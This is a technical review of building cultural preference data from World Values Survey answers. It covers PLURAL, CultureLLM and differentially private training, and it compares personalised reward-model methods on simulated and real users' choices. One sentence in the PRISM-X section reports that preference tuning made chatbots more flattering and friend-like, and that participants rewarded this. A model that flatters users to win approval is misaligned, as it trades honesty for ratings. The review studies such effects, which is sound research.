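The World Values Survey, the source of the two Inglehart-Welzel scales, began in 1981 and has covered almost 120 societies, home to nearly 95% of the world's population. Each national team must use the same core questionnaire, translated into the local language, and an international committee must accept the sampling plan before interviews begin. Interviewers mostly visit people at home, according to the survey's Indonesian team. For an earlier round, the International Household Survey Network's catalogue lists a minimum of 1,200 interviews in most countries, with samples representing everyone aged 18 or over in private households, whatever their citizenship or language.

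The European Values Study runs similar surveys in Europe. In the 2017 to 2022 round, the two questionnaires shared a core set of questions, and the two programmes merged the answers to them. The merged data, the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS Joint 2017 file* (2024), is free to download and covers 156,658 people in 92 countries and territories. Nearly every country in it has at least 1,000 respondents, whereas most countries in PRISM have only a few. *PLURAL*, whose dataset is built on this file, calls it the Integrated Values Survey, but that is officially the name of a larger collection, the World Values Survey's *WVS/EVS trend 1981-2022* (2024), with 666,907 interviews.

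The merged file has broad coverage but only 231 variables, compared with 606 in the World Values Survey's own file for the same round. Most of the answers are several years old, though India's date from 2023, according to the European Values Study's *new dataset versions*. The next round of interviews began in January 2024, according to the University of Michigan's *WVS World Values Survey*.

Multiple-choice survey answers make it easy to compare a model with a population. As *Cultural Misalignment in Large Language Models* (2026) explains, a researcher can count how many people in a country chose each option and how often a model playing someone from that country chooses it. But the answers don't include the prompt and responses that preference training needs.

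### From a survey answer to a pair

In July 2026 Dhruv Agarwal and three colleagues at Cornell University published *PLURAL*, which uses language models to fill that gap. The survey file lists every question separately, so the researchers first regrouped questions that interviewers had asked together, such as those about the qualities that children should learn. This gave 59 groups.

The researchers then kept only the groups about values, using the psychologist Milton Rokeach's distinction between three kinds of belief. Prescriptive beliefs concern how people ought to behave or which goals are worth pursuing, for example that children should be obedient. Descriptive beliefs concern how the world is, for example whether elections are fair. Primitive beliefs are a person's basic convictions about themselves and the universe, and the researchers also included personal practices in this category.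 Two of the researchers sorted the groups independently and agreed on 80% of them (a kappa of 0.65). They kept the 35 groups that at least one of them had called prescriptive and added six after a second look, for a total of 41.

The filter makes sense for questions about elections, but it removes useful information about the mourners. The researchers give belief in God as an example of a primitive belief, and how often someone attends religious services is another. Whether a bereaved person wants a reply about prayer probably depends more on those answers than on any view of how people ought to live.

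To limit the cost of generation, the researchers drew 100 respondents from each of 20 countries, in proportion to the national mix of sex, four age bands and three levels of education. They simulated 10,000 draws at several sample sizes and found that 100 people were enough to match this mix closely in all 92 countries. A sample that matches on those three traits can still misrepresent a country's values. If 40% of a country holds a belief, an estimate from 100 people has a margin of error of about 10 percentage points.

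For each respondent and question group, the researchers gave a model the person's demographic details, the questions and the answers. They told it to write a first-person request for advice in a specific, realistic situation, then two responses, one arguing for the respondent's answer and one arguing firmly against it. The model wrote five such sets per group. The researchers picked the model at random from GPT-5 Mini, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2. The responses were terse, so they used a second prompt to have a model expand each one into a convincing answer with the same position.

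The researchers report about 500,000 pairs, though 2,000 respondents × 41 groups × 5 sets makes 410,000. Everything is in English so that language differences don't obscure value differences. Each respondent gets their own scenarios, so no two people judge the same pair, as in PERSONA.

### What the person said and what the model added

One of the two pairs the researchers print in full comes from a Brazilian woman in her fifties. They don't print her survey answer, so the one in the table, that she would never join an unofficial strike, is an assumption.

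| Part of the pair | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Brazilian woman, aged 50–59, lower secondary education, city of 100,000 to 500,000 people | Survey record |
| Would never join an unofficial strike | Her answer (assumed here) |
| Works in a factory that has had two accidents this month | Language model |
| Coworkers are discussing an unofficial strike, and she fears for her job | Language model |
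| Preferred response: stay out, and report the dangers to the company or a government agency | Language model, to fit her answer |
| Its reasons: she could be dismissed and unable to support her family | Language model |
| Rejected response: consider joining, because management can't fire everyone | Language model, to oppose her answer |
| She would choose the first response over the second | Inference from her answer |

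She may think that strikes are wrong, dangerous or useless, and the model chose "dangerous". She may also never have worked in a factory, and two accidents in a month might change her mind. The preferred response even refers to "the position you've shared", although the request contains no position. That phrase is probably left over from the expansion prompt.

The other printed pair is for an Indian man over 60 who didn't finish primary school. In the request, he is a rice farmer who mentions "our village" and asks whether to switch crops because of a drought. But according to his survey record, he lives in a city of 100,000 to 500,000 people.

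The researchers read 50 random pairs and judged that 98% followed the survey questions and the direction of the person's answers. They also found a cannabis shop in a scenario set in Japan, where cannabis is illegal. Their check shows that the models took the side they were told to take, but not that respondents would want a chatbot to take that side.

Still, survey answers are a better basis for preference pairs than personas are, because a real person gave the opinion and the only guesswork is in how a model applies it to a situation.

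### Do the pairs keep people's differences?

The researchers tested this on 500 respondents from India, Brazil, Japan, Malaysia and Zimbabwe. They first trained a simple classifier to predict a respondent's country from the survey answers alone. It was right 89.4% of the time, compared with 20% for random guessing.

They then repeated the test on the generated text. A small model turned each response into a list of numbers representing its meaning. They subtracted the numbers for the rejected response from those for the preferred one, and averaged the differences over all of a respondent's pairs. The subtraction is meant to cancel whatever both responses share, such as local names, and leave the direction of the person's values. The classifier identified the respondent's country from these averages 78.0% of the time.

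Most of the information about countries therefore survived, but some of it may come from the models rather than the respondents. The demographic details in the printed examples include the country, so the models had that information when they wrote the responses. If they tended to write a Japanese respondent's preferred response in a more deferential tone, the classifier could pick that up whatever the person had answered. Generating pairs from the same answers with the country labels shuffled would show how much of the 78% comes from such tendencies.

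To check differences within countries, the researchers measured the distance between each pair of respondents from the same country, before and after generation, and compared the two distributions of distances. The mismatch averaged about 5% of the typical distance. This rules out a dataset in which all Indians have the same preferences. It doesn't show that each respondent's preference pairs match their own survey answers, because swapping two Indians' complete sets of pairs would leave the distribution of distances unchanged.

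### Testing trained models against GLOBE

Next the researchers used DPO to train a separate copy of Llama 3.1 8B on each of the five countries' pairs. They scored the copies against GLOBE, a 2004 study of more than 17,300 middle managers in 62 societies. It rates each society on nine dimensions, including assertiveness, collectivism within families and groups, and acceptance of unequal power. GLOBE used different participants and questions from the value surveys, so a model can't do well by memorising answers to those surveys.

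An existing benchmark turns each dimension into 100 dilemmas, such as whether to pay equal bonuses or reward merit. GPT-5 Mini, which had also written some of the training pairs, scored every answer from 1 to 7. The error for a country is the average gap between model and country over the nine dimensions:

error = (|m₁ − c₁| + … + |m₉ − c₉|) / 9

where m is the model's average score on a dimension and c is the country's. Training reduced the error in all five countries, by between 15.7% (Japan) and 27.7% (India). Telling the original model which country the user came from reduced it by 1.4% to 6.3%, which was not significant. Even giving the model the country's nine scores often didn't help.

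India has a second figure because the researchers also used it to test whether real survey answers matter. They ran the same generation process on descriptions from PersonaHub, the large collection of model-written personas. Only about 1,300 of them mentioned India, too few to match the full dataset, so for a fair comparison they used 5,000 pairs from each source.

| Training data for India | Error | Reduction |
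|---|---|---|
| None | 1.304 | |
| PersonaHub, 5,000 pairs | 1.213 | 7.0% |
| *PLURAL*, 5,000 pairs | 1.069 | 18.1% |
| *PLURAL*, all 18,096 pairs | 0.943 | 27.7% |

The survey answers clearly beat this alternative, but it was a weak one. The researchers selected every persona whose description contained the letters "india", which could include a British historian of India or someone from Indiana.

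#### How much of the gain is specific to a country

The researchers report that the trained models kept only about 18% of the variation between countries. On the same scale as the errors above, the real profiles of the five countries differ from one another by 0.494 on average, and the trained models differ by 0.089.

The Indian model's error fell by 0.361, so training moved it at least that far from the original Llama. That is about four times the average distance between one country's model and another's, so most of the movement was common to all five models. This changes the meaning of the headline result. If the Brazilian model is 0.089 from the Indian one, its error for India is at most 1.03, at least 21% lower than the original Llama's. A general shift, for instance towards the middle of the scale, would bring a model closer to every country at once.

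The remaining error for India, 0.943, is also nearly twice the typical distance between two countries. Part of it may come from comparing managers' questionnaire scores with a judge's ratings of chatbot answers, since the managers and the judge may not use the scale in the same way. Scoring each trained model against the other four countries' profiles would show how much it had learned about its own country.

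The researchers blame the training method rather than the data. When they fine-tuned the model directly on the preferred responses, it kept 23% of the variation after one pass through the data and 30% after two. DPO also pools the 100 respondents in each country, so although the dataset preserves their disagreements, training again pulls the model towards whatever most of them favour.

Training improved scores on seven of the nine dimensions. Scores worsened for humane orientation, which covers kindness and generosity, and barely changed for gender egalitarianism. The researchers suspect that safety training makes the model less likely to give answers that treat men and women unequally, even where those answers would fit a country's profile. Their own data does include contentious views. For example, if a respondent said that bribery can be justified, the pipeline wrote a preferred response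 defending it.

### What human evaluators judged

The researchers then recruited 176 people through Prolific. For each of ten dilemmas, participants read two short answers and chose the one "more typical of values commonly held" in their country. The table gives the estimated probability that they chose the answer from the model trained on survey-based pairs.

| Compared with | India | Brazil | Japan | Overall |
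|---|---|---|---|---|
| The original Llama | 0.72 | 0.58 (not significant) | 0.71 | 0.66 |
| Llama trained on Community Alignment | 0.62 | 0.52 (not significant) | | 0.57 (not significant) |

A model trained on a third as many pairs, all from invented choices, did at least as well here as one trained on real people's choices, and did better in India. But this result reflects which answers evaluators judged typical of their country, not which they preferred. Evaluators also said which answer fitted their own values, but the researchers left those replies out of their analysis because the sample was too small to represent a country. One Japanese evaluator wrote that Japan prizes harmony while they personally cared more about individual expression, so a chatbot that gave them the typical answer would serve them badly.

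The figures probably also overstate how often the difference would be visible. The researchers used the 36 of 900 dilemmas on which the two models' automated scores differed most. This doesn't favour either model, but on an ordinary dilemma the answers would be more alike and the evaluators' choices closer to chance. Most of the Indian evaluators were men, and 52 of 68 were under 30, so their judgments of what is typically Indian may reflect the views of young men.

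Evaluators could also reward local details. For a question about a family reunion, the trained model suggested a WhatsApp group, which an evaluator called "quintessentially Indian". The suggestion is good, but it probably came from the language model's existing associations with India rather than from what respondents had said about their values.

### Training on a country's average answer

An earlier approach invents much less, but it also keeps much less of the survey's detail. Li, Sitaram and colleagues (*CultureLLM*, 2024) took 50 questions from the World Values Survey and averaged each culture's responses into a single answer per question. They defined nine cultures by language, so Jordan and Iraq together represent Arabic culture, and Mexico and Argentina represent Spanish culture. GPT-4 reworded the questions to produce more examples with the same answers. Li and colleagues then fine-tuned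 GPT-3.5 to give each culture's answer, at a cost of about $6 per model.

These are questions with answers, not preference pairs, and only the wording is invented. Even rewording can change the meaning, as in the paper's version of "make my parents proud" that is about bringing "vanity" to one's parents. Averaging the answers loses more information. If half of a country strongly agrees and half strongly disagrees, the average is a neutral answer that nobody gave, and the model learns it as the culture's opinion.

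Li and colleagues tested the models mostly on detecting offensive language, hate speech and spam in the nine languages, where their average score beat GPT-3.5's by 8.1%. It isn't obvious why views on religion or migration should help a model recognise spam, and later work suggests the training may have helped partly by making models better at following instructions. Adilazuarda, Liu and colleagues repeated the method with newer open models and ten cultures in *From Surveys to Narratives* (2025). An untuned Llama 3.1 8B improved from 23.8 to 27.2 out of 100 on the offensive-language tests, but part of that gain came from giving fewer nonsensical or off-topic answers. The version already trained to follow instructions fell from 30.0 to 28.0.

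They also checked whether each culture's model did best on its own culture's tests. Their measure divides each model's score on its home tests by the best score any of the models achieved there, then averages over cultures. If the Korean model scores 30 on Korean texts and the best model there, the Turkish one, scores 40, Korea contributes 0.75. The instruction-following Llama scored 0.76, well short of 1.0, which would mean that every culture's own model was the best on its tests. Survey data alone had tended to blur the differences between cultures.

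Adding NormAd, a collection of everyday situations that illustrate social norms, was the most effective remedy. It raised the measure to 0.89 for Llama, but only by 0.02 for the other two models. Adding Wikipedia articles as well cancelled the gain in all three models. *PLURAL* also uses scenarios, but generates them from individual answers.

### Protecting the people who answered

Survey answers about religion, sex and politics are sensitive, and a trained model can leak them. Qi, Wang and Wang (2026), in *Differential Privacy Protected Preference Alignment on Survey Derived Data*, published in October, trained a model on regional averages from the World Values Survey. An attacker with access to that model had a high chance of telling which region a set of answers came from. The three researchers then tested ways to train with a formal guarantee called label differential privacy. Suppose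 two training sets are identical except for one label, meaning one recorded answer. The guarantee limits how much that change can affect the model that comes out:

P(model from one set is in O) ≤ e^ε × P(model from the other set is in O) + δ

Here O is any set of possible models, δ is a small allowance for failure (zero in the simplest version), and ε sets the strength of the protection. When ε is small, the finished model reveals little about the answer.

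The simplest method, randomised response, sometimes replaces the true label with another chosen at random. With K options, it keeps the true label with probability e^ε/(e^ε + K − 1). For a question with four options, that is 48% when ε is 1 and 98% when ε is 5. This method predicted survey answers more accurately than one that added noise to the training process itself. But its best result with the larger of two models came at ε = 16, where e^ε is about 8.9 million and almost none of 1,500 labels would be expected to change. Training at that setting is effectively ordinary training, with almost no privacy guarantee. Qi and colleagues acknowledge that large values of ε give only limited practical protection.

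The trade-off between privacy and accuracy looks better on GlobalOpinionQA. The share of answers the model put on the wrong option fell from 37% before training to 18% after ordinary training and 19% with randomised response at ε = 5. At ε = 1, which gives much stronger privacy protection, it was 29%.

The label in the main experiment is the median answer of a whole group, so the method hides the group's typical answer to a question more than any one person's answer. Each question also enters training in 20 rewordings, and noise is added to each label separately. Anyone who could recover those 20 labels could guess the true one by taking the most common, so the privacy guarantee for the question as a whole weakens from ε to 20ε. This attack hardly matters for the World Values Survey, because anyone can download the regional answers. The method would matter more for a company that had surveyed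 its own users.

Label privacy would not carry over easily to pairs like those in *PLURAL*, because it assumes that the text around the label reveals nothing private. That holds for a standard survey question, but a model that had seen the Brazilian woman's answer wrote her request and both responses. Randomly swapping which response counts as preferred would leave her age, her city and perhaps her opinion in the text.

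## Whether results about training methods hold on real people's choices

Researchers make synthetic preference data mostly to develop training methods that adapt a model to different users. On simulated users, some of these methods predict choices far better than a model that ignores who is choosing. On real people's recorded choices, the same methods usually improve on that model by a few percentage points at best, and several do worse.

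### Eight methods on three datasets

Dong and colleagues made the most direct comparison, testing eight methods on P-SOUPS, PersonalLLM and the five annotators' choices between Reddit summaries. The table shows the share of choices each method predicted correctly after training on the largest number of pairs.

| Method | What it uses about the person | P-SOUPS | PersonalLLM | Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
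| General reward model, not trained on the dataset | Nothing | 51% | 62% | 65% |
| Pooled reward model | Nothing | 49% | 74% | 64% |
| Retrieval | Three past choices on similar prompts, shown to a language model | 48% | 51% | 49% |
| Conditional model | An identifier placed before the prompt | 50% | 72% | 61% |
| Group preference optimisation (GPO) | Numerical codes for past choices, read by a small added network | 51% | 81% | 59% |
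| Variational preference learning (VPL) | Past choices, compressed into a probability distribution over tastes | 62% | 74% | 64% |
| Separate models | A whole reward model trained on that person's pairs | 80% | 86% | 62% |
| Personalized RM | A learned vector for each person | 86% | 88% | 68% |

Personalized RM did best on all three datasets. It trains one reward model for everybody, along with a short vector for each person and a generic vector for people it has not met:

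loss = α × (loss using the person's own vector) + (1 − α) × (loss using the generic vector)

The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much training focuses on individuals. Because everyone shares the same underlying model, one person's choices also help predict another's.

Dong and colleagues report that methods differ by up to 36% when users strongly disagree, which is the gap between Personalized RM and the conditional model on the synthetic dataset P-SOUPS. On real people's choices between Reddit summaries, every method except retrieval scored between 59% and 68%. The general reward model beat every method there except Personalized RM, though it had seen none of these annotators' choices. Separate models were the second-best method on both synthetic datasets, but they did slightly worse than the pooled model on the Reddit summaries.

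Dong and colleagues also conclude that personalisation protects minority viewpoints. Their evidence is one of PersonalLLM's eight simulated users, who agrees with the majority only 33% of the time. The pooled model predicted 35% of this user's choices, Personalized RM 57%, and a separate model 71%, so the method with the best average was not the best for the minority. VPL's results for all eight users are identical to the pooled model's, so either VPL learned nothing about individuals here or someone copied a row by mistake. The data from the five real annotators could not test the conclusion, because all five agreed with the majority at least 81% of the time.

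### How much there is to gain

Differences between the datasets largely explain these results. The simulated users of P-SOUPS disagree on every pair and match the majority's choice only 51% to 59% of the time. The Reddit annotators disagree on 49% of pairs and match the majority's choice 81% to 87% of the time.

How far a personalised model could improve on the majority vote also depends on how consistent people are. Dong and colleagues mark the consistency of the Reddit annotators as unknown, so the following calculation is only an illustration. Suppose a person has a usual choice on each pair and follows it with probability q. She repeats her own choice with probability s = q² + (1 − q)². Solving for q gives

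best possible accuracy = q = (1 + √(2s − 1)) / 2

because no model can do better than always predicting her usual choice. If she repeats herself 85% of the time, the limit is about 92%. The last column subtracts the majority-vote accuracy of the Reddit annotators.

| How often people repeat a choice | Best possible accuracy | Room above the majority vote, Reddit summaries |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 85% | 0 to 4 points |
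| 79% | 88% | 1 to 7 points |
| 85% | 92% | 5 to 11 points |
| 90% | 95% | 8 to 14 points |

The second row comes from PRISM-X, where Kirk and colleagues report an average rank correlation (Kendall's τ) of 0.57 between participants' ratings and rankings of the four chatbots. If ties were rare, the ratings and rankings put about 79% of pairs of chatbots in the same order. Choices made several weeks apart would probably agree less.

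The simulated users in P-SOUPS are perfectly consistent, so the highest possible score is 100%, and there are 41 to 49 points of room for improvement. That room exists because the designers gave the users opposite instructions.

If someone repeats 85% of her choices, a model could predict at most 92% of them, and the limit may be lower. If she is certain about 70% of pairs and chooses at random on the rest, she still repeats 85% of her choices, but no model could predict more than 85% of them. That would leave at most 4 points of improvement over the majority vote on the Reddit data. However, each annotator's own vote counts toward the majority, which makes majority-vote accuracy somewhat too high, so the real room for improvement is larger.

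The pooled model predicted 64% of the Reddit choices correctly, about 20 points below the majority vote, so most of its errors had little to do with individual taste. Improving the pooled model could raise accuracy by more than perfect personalisation would then add. Personalized RM was 4 points more accurate than the pooled model, but this gain may not come from learning individual tastes, because Personalized RM was still far less accurate than the majority vote.

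Reward models can have low accuracy even when simulated users follow a fixed formula. Choi and colleagues tested an "oracle" that was given each user's type and used a separate reward model for each type. It predicted only 62% to 67% of choices, and Choi and colleagues suspect that their small language models missed subtle differences between the responses. The gap between the oracle and the pooled model was about 5 points in three of their four main settings, and under 3 in the other.

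### Whether personalisation harms safety and reasoning

Dong and colleagues also warn of a "personalization tax". They report that training the general reward model further on each dataset led to losses of up to 20% on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model picks the better of two responses.

| Further training | Safety: pooled | Safety: separate models | Reasoning: pooled | Reasoning: separate models |
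|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 92% | 92% | 84% | 84% |
| P-SOUPS | 70% | 82% | 58% | 77% |
| PersonalLLM | 83% | 88% | 75% | 83% |
| Reddit summaries | 87% | 93% | 83% | 84% |

The pooled model, which isn't personalised, lost more than the separate models in every case. On P-SOUPS it lost 22 points on safety and 26 on reasoning, compared with 10 and 7 for the separate models. The conditional model fell even further on reasoning, to 54%. "Tax" is therefore a misleading name for most of this loss. A likelier cause is that P-SOUPS labels the same response as preferred for one user and rejected for another. For a model that can't distinguish the users, these labels are contradictory, and training on them can damage its existing abilities.

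The separate models' smaller losses may be a real effect of adapting to users with extreme preferences, but those users were simulated. Separate models trained on the five real annotators had no such losses. This is only mildly reassuring, because a preference between two summaries of a Reddit post seldom has anything to do with safety.

### The same methods in other hands

Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues (2025), in *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs*, built a test from the choices of 723 PRISM participants and 131 visitors to Chatbot Arena. They kept people with at least five pairs, used GPT-4o-mini to select prompts on which tastes might differ, and then kept only the pairs on which five LLM judges disagreed most. This removes the easy pairs, so every method has low accuracy. The remaining pairs are hard for models, but they aren't necessarily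 the ones people disagree about.

SynthesizeMe uses a language model to explain a person's past choices, keeps the explanations that help predict that person's other choices, and writes a persona from them. It then adds a few informative past choices as examples. Giving this material to an LLM judge raised its accuracy. On PRISM, the largest Llama model tested improved from 54.4% to 57.8% at best, using only the examples. With only the persona, its accuracy fell to 53.8%.

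An ordinary reward model, trained on everyone's pairs with no information about who made each choice, reached 63.5% with the same Llama model. It beat GPO at every model size, and it beat VPL and PAL at the two sizes where Ryan and colleagues could run them. PAL is Chen and colleagues' method of placing each user among a few prototype users.

The table shows results from several papers as percentage-point gains over the non-personalised reward model in the same paper. The last column shows the gain for the method each paper introduces.

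| Data and source | Accuracy without personalisation | VPL | GPO | PAL | Personalized RM | Paper's own method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Simulated users** | | | | | | |
| P-SOUPS, Dong and colleagues | 49% | +13 | +2 | | +37 | |
| PersonalLLM, Dong and colleagues | 74% | 0 | +7 | | +14 | |
| PersonalLLM, Zhao and colleagues | 83.2% | −2.0 | −2.6 | | +3.3 | +5.5 |
| DSP, Zhao and colleagues | 71.7% | −1.4 | −0.1 | | +5.4 | +6.4 |
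| UF-P-2, Choi and colleagues | 62.0% | +0.4 | | +0.6 | | +1.9 |
| UF-P-4, Choi and colleagues | 56.8% | +2.1 | | +0.4 | | +6.1 |
| **Real people** | | | | | | |
| Reddit summaries, Dong and colleagues | 64% | 0 | −5 | | +4 | |
| Reddit summaries, Chen and colleagues | 59.3% | | | +0.4 | | (PAL) |
| PRISM, Ryan and colleagues | 64.3% | −6.1 | −7.8 | −10.1 | | −1.2 |
| PRISM, Zhang and colleagues | 57.1% | +1.1 | −0.6 | | | +1.4 |
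| Chatbot Arena, Ryan and colleagues | 68.3% | −13.4 | −11.6 | −11.6 | | +1.4 |
| Chatbot Arena, Zhang and colleagues | 54.1% | +0.9 | +2.6 | | | +3.4 |

(For Choi and colleagues, the table uses the larger language model and the version in which every user makes the same number of choices. For PRISM and Chatbot Arena, it uses the 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and for SynthesizeMe the better of two versions.)

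In the PRISM rows, whether VPL beats a non-personalised model depends on which paper's baseline is used. Zhang and colleagues, who built EpiPersona, report the same accuracy for VPL as Ryan and colleagues, 58.23%, with the same margin of error. But VPL is 1.1 points better than the non-personalised model in one paper and 6.1 points worse in the other, because the baselines differ. Ryan and colleagues trained theirs on all of the available data, including people and pairs that their filter had removed. Zhang and colleagues probably trained theirs on the smaller filtered set.

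Both baselines are valid, but they test different things. With the same small amount of data, information about the person seems to help slightly, though EpiPersona's 1.4-point gain on PRISM is within the margin of error. However, a developer can train on everyone's data, and here thousands of choices by strangers were more useful than a handful by the person. At the 8-billion-parameter size, EpiPersona reached 58.5% on PRISM, almost 6 points below the plain model of Ryan and colleagues.

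The results in the synthetic rows are also inconsistent. GPO gains 7 points on PersonalLLM in one paper and loses 2.6 in another. The two papers built their simulated users differently, so experiments on "PersonalLLM" may involve quite different populations.

### When people judge the trained models

A more accurate reward model is useful only if it leads to responses that people like better. PRISM-X tested this with four versions of Llama, three of which used what the participants had said or chosen in 2023. Kirk and colleagues gave one chatbot a learned vector for each participant, using the language-model version of Personalized RM. They trained another by ordinary DPO on all the participants' choices. The third had a description of the participant in its instructions.

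| Chatbot | Chosen for the best first response | Average rating compared with the untuned model |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned, with a vector for each participant | 31.8% | +5.8 points out of 100 |
| Tuned on pooled choices | 28.5% | +4.3 |
| Untuned | 22.0% | |
| Given a description of the participant | 17.7% | −3.6 |

The pooled model achieved three quarters of the personalised model's gain in ratings. After full conversations, participants rated the personalised model 1.5 points higher than the pooled one, but did not rank it first significantly more often. The description in the instructions made results worse, mostly because it led to shorter replies.

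Both tuned models wrote longer replies, which people tend to prefer. When Kirk and colleagues adjusted for length, the personalised model kept a significant advantage over the untuned one, while the pooled model's advantage shrank much more. So the vectors may have captured something about individuals. The training also made the models more flattering and more likely to act like a friend, which most participants rewarded.

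This is one experiment, with an 8-billion-parameter model and few choices per person (a median of 19 in the original PRISM data). Personalisation might help more with hundreds of choices from each user.

### Which claims carry over

Proofs that a method can fail carry over best to real people, because they depend on arithmetic and not on who the users are. Choi and colleagues found that the pooled model was right on 74.5% of the pairs in UF-P-2 on which the two types of user agree, and on 49.9% of those on which they disagree. The second figure would be about half for any two opposed groups of equal size, real or synthetic. The result can't show how many pairs real users would disagree on.

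A personalised method that fails on simulated users may also fail on real people. VPL scored 50.3% on the disputed pairs, so it hardly separated two types of perfectly consistent users, and there is little reason to expect it to separate less consistent people whose tastes overlap. One such failure isn't conclusive, though, because a method can fail on one dataset and learn from another. GPO learned nothing from P-SOUPS but a good deal from Dong and colleagues' version of PersonalLLM.

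**Checks that a method recovers known groups** show that it can find groups if they exist. Chen and colleagues simulated users with up to six interests, and PAL's accuracy rose towards 100% as the number of prototypes in the model approached the true number. On real Reddit choices, accuracy was 59.3% with one prototype, 59.7% with five and 59.5% with ten. Those annotators may not fall into groups, or PAL may have missed the groups, and we can't check which because the true groups among real people are unknown.

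Real people's choices come with no known groups to check a method's results against, so the closest substitute is what people say about themselves. SynthesizeMe infers a persona from each PRISM participant's choices. Ryan and colleagues used GPT-4o-mini to judge whether each persona matched the participant's own statement of what they wanted. It judged 56% of the correct pairings to be matches, compared with about 47% of pairings with a random participant. The personas carry some information about the people, but much less than the recovery of known groups would suggest.

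In Dong and colleagues' tests, Personalized RM ranked first and retrieval last on both PersonalLLM and the Reddit summaries, but the order of the six methods between them mostly reversed. Leaving out one tie, those six form 14 pairs, of which 4 had the same order on both datasets and 10 had the opposite order. Many of the gaps on the Reddit data are only a point or two, so some of the reversals are probably due to chance. Still, a researcher who used PersonalLLM to choose between GPO and a pooled model would have picked the one that did worse on real people's choices.

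**The sizes of gains** hardly carry over from synthetic data to real people's choices. PAL beat a single shared model by 20 points on the colour-filtered images of Pick-a-Filter, by 7 points in the simulation without text, and by 0.4 points on Reddit summaries. The gain depends on how much the users disagree, which the designer decides in synthetic data. We therefore can't tell from any number in the upper half of the table how much a religious minority would gain from a personalised chatbot.

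**The number of choices needed from each new user** is probably higher for real people than results on synthetic users suggest. GPO came close to its best accuracy for a new PersonalLLM user after 30 of that user's pairs, and Choi and colleagues say that eight are enough in practice on UF-P. The pooled model's scores imply that the two types in UF-P-2 disagree on about half of the pairs, so only about four of eight choices help to tell them apart. Four are plenty if users are perfectly consistent. But if a person follows her leaning only 80% of the time, a model would need about nine such choices, or 18 in all, to identify her type about 98% of the time. Real people also don't fall into two known types, which probably raises the number further.

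The human data doesn't show that a few choices are enough to learn a person's preferences. On Chatbot Arena, SynthesizeMe's accuracy rose by about 0.8 points for each extra choice, and Ryan and colleagues could test no more than 15. Separate models for the five Reddit annotators still did worse than the pooled model after training on 35,000 choices, although separate models were ahead after 1,000 on the synthetic datasets.

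### Whether an imperfect simulation is good enough

Dong and colleagues defend synthetic data by citing a 2025 paper by Krisztian Balog and ChengXiang Zhai for the view that a simulation need not be perfect to be useful. Dong and colleagues add that their own synthetic datasets are controlled settings that show how a dataset's properties affect each method.

The evidence supports using simulated users for some purposes. Experiments with them showed that some methods couldn't detect any disagreement. They also identified Personalized RM as promising, and it did best on real summaries, while a close relative did best in PRISM-X. Experiments of that size with real people would have been expensive, if they were possible at all.

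But the defence doesn't cover a developer's decision about whether personalisation is worth its drawbacks, including storing a record of each user's opinions. That decision depends on how much personalisation improves on a good pooled model, and simulations are least reliable at estimating this. In PRISM-X, participants ranked the personalised model first and the pooled model second, but GPT-4o reversed that order when it judged the participants' own conversations. A researcher relying on those simulated judgements would have concluded that personalisation made the model worse.

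Synthetic data may be more useful for training than for testing. *FSPO* (2025) trains a model on synthetic preferences to adapt to a user from a few examples, then tests it on people. Each participant labels a fixed set of pairs, and the researchers compare the model's answers to new questions with a baseline model's. Ryan and colleagues cite the paper as evidence that training on synthetic data helps a model generalise to real users. The most informative baseline for such a test is a model tuned on the same data without the personal examples, because in PRISM-X pooled tuning alone produced most of the improvement.

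Researchers could also easily make the simulations less favorable to the methods being tested. Reversing a random 8% of the choices in P-SOUPS would make each simulated user repeat a choice about 85% of the time. Adding pairs on which all the users agree would lower the rate of disagreement from 100% to the 49% seen among the Reddit annotators. If a method's lead disappears under these changes, it is unlikely to hold on real people's choices.

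## What can be concluded about people in different countries

Work on personalised training is often motivated by the variety of the world's values but tested on constructed groups, such as imagined users who care only about honesty or only about helpfulness. A method that serves both of those groups may not serve a chatbot's users in India, Brazil and France. The inference from one to the other depends on four assumptions, all of which the designer makes true in constructed data.

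| Premise | Why it holds for constructed groups |
|---|---|
| People fall into distinct groups | The designer wrote the groups |
| The groups are countries | The designer can attach any label to a group |
| Members of a group resemble one another | They follow the same rule, or nearly the same |
| Survey answers predict which chatbot response a person wants | A model or rule derives the choice from the answers |

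### How much people differ between and within countries

Fischer and Schwartz (2011), in *Whence differences in value priorities?*, compared how much importance people give to different values, using three sets of data: students and teachers in 67 countries (41,968 people), representative samples from 19 European countries (42,359), and World Values Survey samples from 62 countries (84,887). They found more agreement than disagreement across countries about which values matter most. People nearly everywhere gave high importance to values connected with autonomy, relationships and competence. Only conformity values, which include obedience and respect for parents, varied roughly as one would expect if people within each country shared a distinct view. A person's country may therefore matter more for a question about the care of elderly parents than for most other questions.

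Hanel, Maio and Manstead (2018), in *A New Way to Look at the Data*, measured how similar countries are. They took the answers of 86,272 people in 60 countries from the World Values Survey and compared every two countries on 22 measures, including personal values, trust and moral attitudes. Their method draws a bell curve for each country and takes the area that the two curves share:

overlap = 2 × Φ(−d/2)

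Here d is the difference between the two countries' averages divided by the standard deviation within countries, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. The average d was 0.39 and the average overlap was 84%.

An invented example shows what a difference of that size means for a developer. People in two countries with equal populations rate, from 0 to 10, how strongly they agree that grown children should take in a parent who can no longer live alone. The averages are 4.6 and 5.4, and the standard deviation is 2 in both countries, so d is 0.4. Suppose everyone above 5 wants a chatbot to suggest that the parent move in with a grown child, and everyone below 5 wants it to suggest paid care. If the ratings are roughly normally distributed, about 42% of people in the first country and 58% in the second want it to suggest moving in.

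A model that gives everyone the same reply pleases half of all users. With two models, one per country, each giving the reply most users there prefer, the share rises to 58%. A model given each user's opinion would please all of them, so knowing only the country provides about a sixth of the possible improvement.

Countries are much further apart on some subjects. In the last column of the table, as in the example, the dividing line between the two preferences is assumed to fall midway between the countries' averages.

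| Countries and subject | Overlap | Pleased by their own country's majority reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all pairs and subjects | 84% | 58% |
| India and Libya, trust in science | 42% | 79% |
| Rwanda and Sweden, domestic violence | 28% | 86% |
| Pakistan and the Netherlands, sexual and personal morality | 6% | 97% |

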